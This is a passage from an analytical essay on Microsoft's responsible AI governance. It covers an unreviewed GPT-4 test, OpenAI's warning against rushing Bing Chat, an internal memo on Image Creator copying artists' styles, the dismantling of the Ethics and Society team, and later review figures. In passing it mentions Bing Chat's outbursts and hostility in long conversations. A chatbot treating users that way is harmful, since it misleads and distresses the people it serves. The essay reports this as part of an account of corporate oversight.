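The test apparently did little direct harm. Farrow and Marantz write that this and other lapses "did not cause security crises", and Campbell testified that the model did not present a huge risk, but she was worried about the precedent. She said that as the technology became more powerful, OpenAI needed safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably". Her concern is sensible, because a company that can skip a review when the stakes are low may also skip it when they are high. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the matter was "kind of completely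 ignored".

The board did not approve everything, however. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. The board's authority remained unclear even inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had not been truthful with her about whether a later model needed the board's review, according to Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

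It is unclear which model the user who complained in November 2022 was talking to. Microsoft's statement about "earlier models" implies that it was not GPT-4, but the company said this long before it acknowledged the GPT-4 test. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) traces the Sydney persona to the unapproved test. If he is right, Microsoft had a public report of the fault in an early version of the model it was about to launch.

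### OpenAI's advice to slow down

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the dangers of rushing to integrate its technology "without training it more". An article reproduced by HKCERT quotes this passage and says the Journal's sources were people familiar with the partnership. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* says Microsoft ignored the advice. That may be a little strong, since Microsoft began with a limited preview, but it launched without the extra training.

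OpenAI's advice is the closest thing on record to a specific warning. OpenAI identified insufficient training as the problem, which fits the common guess that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had built the model, so Microsoft could not easily dismiss the advice as uninformed.

However, OpenAI stood to gain if Microsoft waited, because ChatGPT competed directly with Bing Chat, as Dixit (2023) points out in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Microsoft executives, for their part, complained that they had received only a few weeks' notice before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Still, Bing Chat's behavior soon confirmed OpenAI's warning. Dixit writes that Microsoft needed several months of work before users could again have long conversations without outbursts.

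### Whether voluntary rules can work

Microsoft had adopted its principles voluntarily. Reid Blackman, who advises companies on AI ethics, concluded from the launch that a company will follow such principles only while they do little harm to its business, and will stop once a competitor threatens to get ahead. He therefore argued that only law can make companies behave ethically when doing so hurts their business.

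Smith had already conceded part of this in his post of 2 February, writing that "not all organizations will adopt responsible practices voluntarily" and that countries would need to legislate. But he expected voluntary work by responsible companies to prepare the way for these laws. This is the best reply to Blackman, because a law requiring companies to test chatbots for harmful conversations would have been hard to enforce in early 2023, when people at Microsoft and elsewhere were still inventing the tests. Smith also wanted regulation to focus on the highest-risk applications, and such a law might not have covered a search chatbot.

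The reply explains why voluntary work is useful, but not why a company would keep doing it under pressure. The GPT-4 test in India supports Blackman on this point. The two companies had written the rule themselves and agreed on who would apply it, yet Microsoft apparently went ahead without the review and suffered no known penalty, which a regulator could at least have imposed.

Smith has since put more emphasis on enforcement. In October 2026 he called for stronger safety regulation, legal accountability and emergency brakes for AI systems, according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI is less regulated than milk’* (2026).

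## The closing of the Ethics and Society team

The Responsible AI Standard requires a product team to list the harms its system could cause, but designers will leave out any harm they haven't thought of. The Ethics and Society team's engineers, designers and philosophers helped with this problem by training and advising product leaders. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member recalled that people would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and say "I don't know how this applies". The team showed them how to apply the principles and wrote rules where none existed.

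One of the team's methods was Judgment Call, a role-playing game for designers. Players imagined the harms that an AI product might cause and discussed them during development, when a design is still fairly easy to change. The team published the game as part of a "responsible innovation toolkit". It partly overlapped with the Standard's impact assessment, but a game can get people to think of things beyond the ideas they already have, which are mostly what a form collects. Platformer gives no example of a product that changed because of Judgment Call. The memo on Bing Image Creator is better evidence of the team's contribution.

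### The Image Creator memo

Bing Image Creator uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft launched it in a few countries in October 2022. Before the launch, the Ethics and Society team had seen test results in which a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned in its memo that this could harm artists financially and that their complaints would damage Microsoft's brand.

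In the memo, the team also criticized OpenAI's terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they created. The team considered this promise "ethically suspect" if the model had reproduced somebody's work. It added that few artists had probably agreed to let OpenAI train a model on their pictures.

The team presented these mostly ethical objections largely as risks to the brand, which was probably a sensible way to persuade executives. A former member of the responsible AI team at Twitch, Amazon's streaming service, gave similar advice in a Washington Post article that Prasashan reproduced, saying that ethics researchers need to show their employers that listening to them will avoid problems and make money. But executives can decide that a brand risk is worth taking. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in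 $2 billion a year.

The team proposed that Microsoft either block prompts that named living artists or build a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool without adopting either proposal. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI staff.

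Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes, though it did not describe any. The marketplace would have been a new business, so it is unsurprising that Microsoft had not built one by October. Blocking artists' names would have been much easier. Users could have got around the block by describing a style, but it would have stopped the simple prompts that worked so well in the tests.

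The legal worries soon proved realistic. In February 2023 Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a competing image generator, for allegedly using more than 12 million of its pictures in training without permission. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes the company's later promise to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI products. Microsoft also gave web publishers more control over how it used their content. These controls may help artists who run their own websites, but neither measure prevents a user from requesting a picture in a living artist's style.

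### How Microsoft closed the team

The team peaked at about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft reorganized it, moving most of its members to other parts of the company and leaving about seven on the team.

John Montgomery, a corporate vice president in charge of AI, explained the decision to the team in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones that followed, to customers fast, so much of the team would move elsewhere. One employee asked him to reconsider because the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society, which the employee called "significant". Montgomery answered, "I don't think I will." He also said that the team was "evolving" and not going away, and that product teams would take over some of the central group's responsibilities.

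The October reorganization is more relevant to Bing Chat than the better-known March layoff because it happened while Microsoft was developing the chatbot, before ChatGPT came out. The March layoff came a month after Bing Chat's launch, so it cannot have contributed to the chatbot's failures.

The remaining members joined daily meetings with the Bing team, according to the New York Times article that Communications Today reproduced. In December Montgomery wrote to them that their work was still vital and that more teams "will also need our help". But the members told Platformer that there were too few of them to carry out their plans.

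After the launch, the team put its remaining concerns about Bing Chat in writing: users could become too dependent on it, its mistakes could mislead people, and some users might believe it was human because it called itself "I" and used emojis. The last concern was relevant to conversations like Kevin Roose's, although the Times does not mention any warning about hostility. It also does not report how the Bing team responded.

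On 6 March 2023 Microsoft called the team's remaining members to an online meeting for a "business critical update", where Montgomery told them that the company was eliminating the team after all. Platformer broke the news about a week later, but *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) includes the layoff in the January job cuts, and the Times dates it to mid-March. Platformer's account is the most detailed, and Natasha Crampton's later statement agrees with it on the number of people and the order of events.

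The layoff was part of a round of about 10,000 job cuts. Meyer pointed out that "arguably redundant roles" are an obvious target in such rounds. But seven salaries make almost no difference to Microsoft, so cost alone is a poor explanation. Microsoft's leaders evidently thought they could do without the team, but one employee told Platformer that the decision had put both the business and "human beings" at risk.

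### Kevin Scott's two roles

Scott, whom Montgomery named as a source of the pressure, was also co-chair of the Responsible AI Council. This looks like a conflict of interest, because an employee who thought Microsoft was releasing OpenAI's models too quickly would eventually have had to take the objection to a body Scott helped lead. According to Platformer, team members felt that leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as they tried to ship AI tools faster than competitors.

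A defender of the arrangement could say that responsible AI needs the backing of someone who can give engineers orders. A council of ethicists and lawyers might write good recommendations that no product group followed, whereas Scott could make a group change its plans. An executive can also want a release to be both fast and safe. The recording has Montgomery's description of the pressure rather than Scott's own words, and Montgomery may have exaggerated it to make an unpopular decision easier to defend.

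The defense would be stronger if Scott were known to have used his authority to delay a product. Without a known case, the conflict of interest is the more serious concern, especially because Montgomery gave speed as the reason for breaking up an ethics team. Having Brad Smith as the other chair reduces the problem somewhat, because he ran the company's legal and policy side, but he too belonged to the senior leadership that wanted Bing Chat to succeed.

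### Microsoft's reply

Crampton gave the company's fullest reply in Microsoft's May 2023 post. She wrote that in 2022 Microsoft had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells businesses access to models such as GPT-4, and had moved former Ethics and Society members into some of its user research and design teams. It had then made "the hard decision to wind down the remainder", which affected seven people. She said experience had taught Microsoft which structures worked best for getting responsible AI practices adopted across the company.

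She added that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. The number had grown since 2017, and the company's leaders had committed to hiring more people and assigning more of them full time. Frank Shaw, the Microsoft spokesman, had told The Washington Post in March that some former members of the team were working in other responsible AI groups.

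This is good evidence that Microsoft had not stopped working on AI ethics. Seven people were a small part of the total, and most of the original 30 had apparently kept jobs at the company. However, Crampton gave no figures for earlier years, so readers could not tell how fast the program had grown or whether it had shrunk during the reorganization.

The totals also do not show whether anyone had taken over the team's work. The 350 people included researchers, engineers, policy staff and salespeople, many of whom had never advised on design as the team did. Former team members who moved into design teams may well have continued that work there, which is the best evidence for Microsoft's side. But the team had advised product leaders across the company, and a group without a former member might have had nobody similar to ask.

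Crampton's explanation also differs from Montgomery's, because she emphasized effectiveness and he had talked to his staff about speed. Microsoft may have had both motives, since specialists who work within a product team can give advice sooner and without a separate consultation. But Microsoft gave employees the explanation about speed first and did not give it to the public.

### A central team or embedded specialists

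Crampton argued that "a single team or a single discipline" could not have met Microsoft's objectives, and that the company had followed the model it used for privacy, security and accessibility. Every product group has people responsible for security, because a central team could not inspect every line of code. Similarly, 30 ethicists could not have advised every Microsoft team that wanted to use GPT-4. Specialists in a product group also learn about its plans early and understand its technology.

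Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's AI ethics team until Elon Musk laid her off, told The Washington Post that closer integration with product development could have benefits if companies were serious about it. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, was more doubtful. She told Meyer that when she visited Microsoft several years earlier, it had spread ethical principles through its organization, but that this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the center.

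Microsoft's security practice partly supports Bryson. According to the company's 2024 report, all products must follow its security rules, and central teams monitor compliance. Microsoft therefore combines embedded security staff with strong central oversight. Crampton could reply that her office provided central oversight for responsible AI too. They would then disagree about whether an office that writes rules and reviews risky cases is enough, or whether product teams also need a central group to help them with design.

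The comparison with security has another weakness. A security flaw usually hurts Microsoft or its customers, who will complain and may leave. An image generator that copies a painter's style hurts someone who may not be a customer, so a product group has less reason to spend time on the problem. Specialists inside the group can raise it, but, like the champions, they would be objecting to their own group's plans.

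Central teams have not been very secure either. Twitter laid off all but one member of Chowdhury's 18-person team in November 2022, and Twitch cut its responsible AI team in March 2023. Meta disbanded a team of about two dozen in September 2022 and said that most members had moved to product teams. Google denied a report that it had cut similar jobs. Central teams can also lose internal disputes, as Google's reviewers did over Bard.

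A central team is harder to close unnoticed, though. Microsoft's decision to close a team of seven made international news. The former employee said Twitch also gave new topics to people who had worked on responsible AI as part of other jobs, and this got far less attention. About 220 of the 350 people Crampton counted had other duties. Microsoft could have reduced the time they spent on responsible AI without changing the total of 350.

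The best arrangement is probably to have specialists in the product groups and a central team that can help them and back them up. Microsoft still had part of this after March 2023, but it had closed the part of its central team that specialized in design.

### The program after 2023

Microsoft's first annual report on its responsible AI program, published in 2024, gives a headcount of more than 400 at the end of 2023, up from 350 in the middle of the year. More than half worked on responsible AI full time. If Microsoft counted the same way as in May, the full-time staff had grown from 129 to more than 200 in eight months. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) notes that the added members included existing employees as well as new hires. Some of the growth was in central jobs, such as red teaming and checking whether products were ready to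 launch.

The governance chapters of the next two reports describe the program's structure but give no headcount. The number of reviews, however, has risen considerably:

| Period | Sensitive-use cases | Reviews of generative AI products and features |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 300 | – |
| 2024 | – | more than 1,300 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | more than 450 | nearly 2,500 |

The last figure works out to roughly ten reviews per working day, so most of them are unlikely to be as thorough as the team's study of Image Creator. Like Microsoft's earlier totals, these figures do not show how many reviews ended in a refusal.

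Since 2023 Microsoft has strengthened both its embedded responsible AI staff and its central oversight. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a chain of responsibility inside each division. A corporate vice president answers for the division's compliance and sits on the Responsible AI Council, a division lead runs the process, and lead champions help individual teams. This gives embedded staff a senior executive to turn to, although that executive also wants the division's products to ship. Central experts review generative AI products before release and can add requirements. A red team independent of the product groups simulates attacks on the riskiest systems.

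The Office of Responsible AI has also taken on some of the Ethics and Society team's former design work. Its sensitive-use reviewers include specialists in user research and social science. In 2024 they advised the developers of Copilot Voice, a spoken version of the chatbot that succeeded Bing Chat. They coordinated the red teaming and helped design tests for risks such as imitating a real person's voice. The developers then added a control to block speech that differs too much from the available voices. In another case, the reviewers set requirements for a tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports. Its developers left the tool off by default and made a radiologist approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record.

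Microsoft chose these examples, so they may show the process at its best, but they suggest that high-risk products now get detailed design help. For more routine products, much of the guidance is automated. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) explains that employees answer a few factual questions about a product and software directs them to the relevant requirements. This should help people who do not know how the rules apply to them, but it is less likely to reveal harms that no rule covers, which Judgment Call was designed to do. The office started a program in 2025 to look for gaps in the rules, but the program concentrates on new capabilities, such as chatbots that remember earlier conversations.

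Aether's current status is less clear. The 2024 report describes its members as researchers who keep the program up to date, and the 2025 report still lists it among the teams that help identify and manage risks. The governance chapter of the 2026 report does not mention it. This omission is weak evidence that Aether's role has shrunk, but it does not indicate that Microsoft has closed it.

Smith and Scott still lead the council, which meets quarterly, and Scott is now also executive vice president of AI. The conflict of interest that critics could see in 2023 therefore remains. Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. This change might help employees who object to their own division's plans.

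The rewritten Standard of 2026 includes a policy on sensitive interactions, which covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. Developers must use techniques to prevent humanlike behavior and set boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement". These rules address two of the concerns that the Ethics and Society team recorded shortly before Microsoft closed it: dependence on a chatbot and the belief that it is human. Microsoft does not credit the team for the rules, and a more likely reason for the policy is that more people are turning to chatbots for emotional support.
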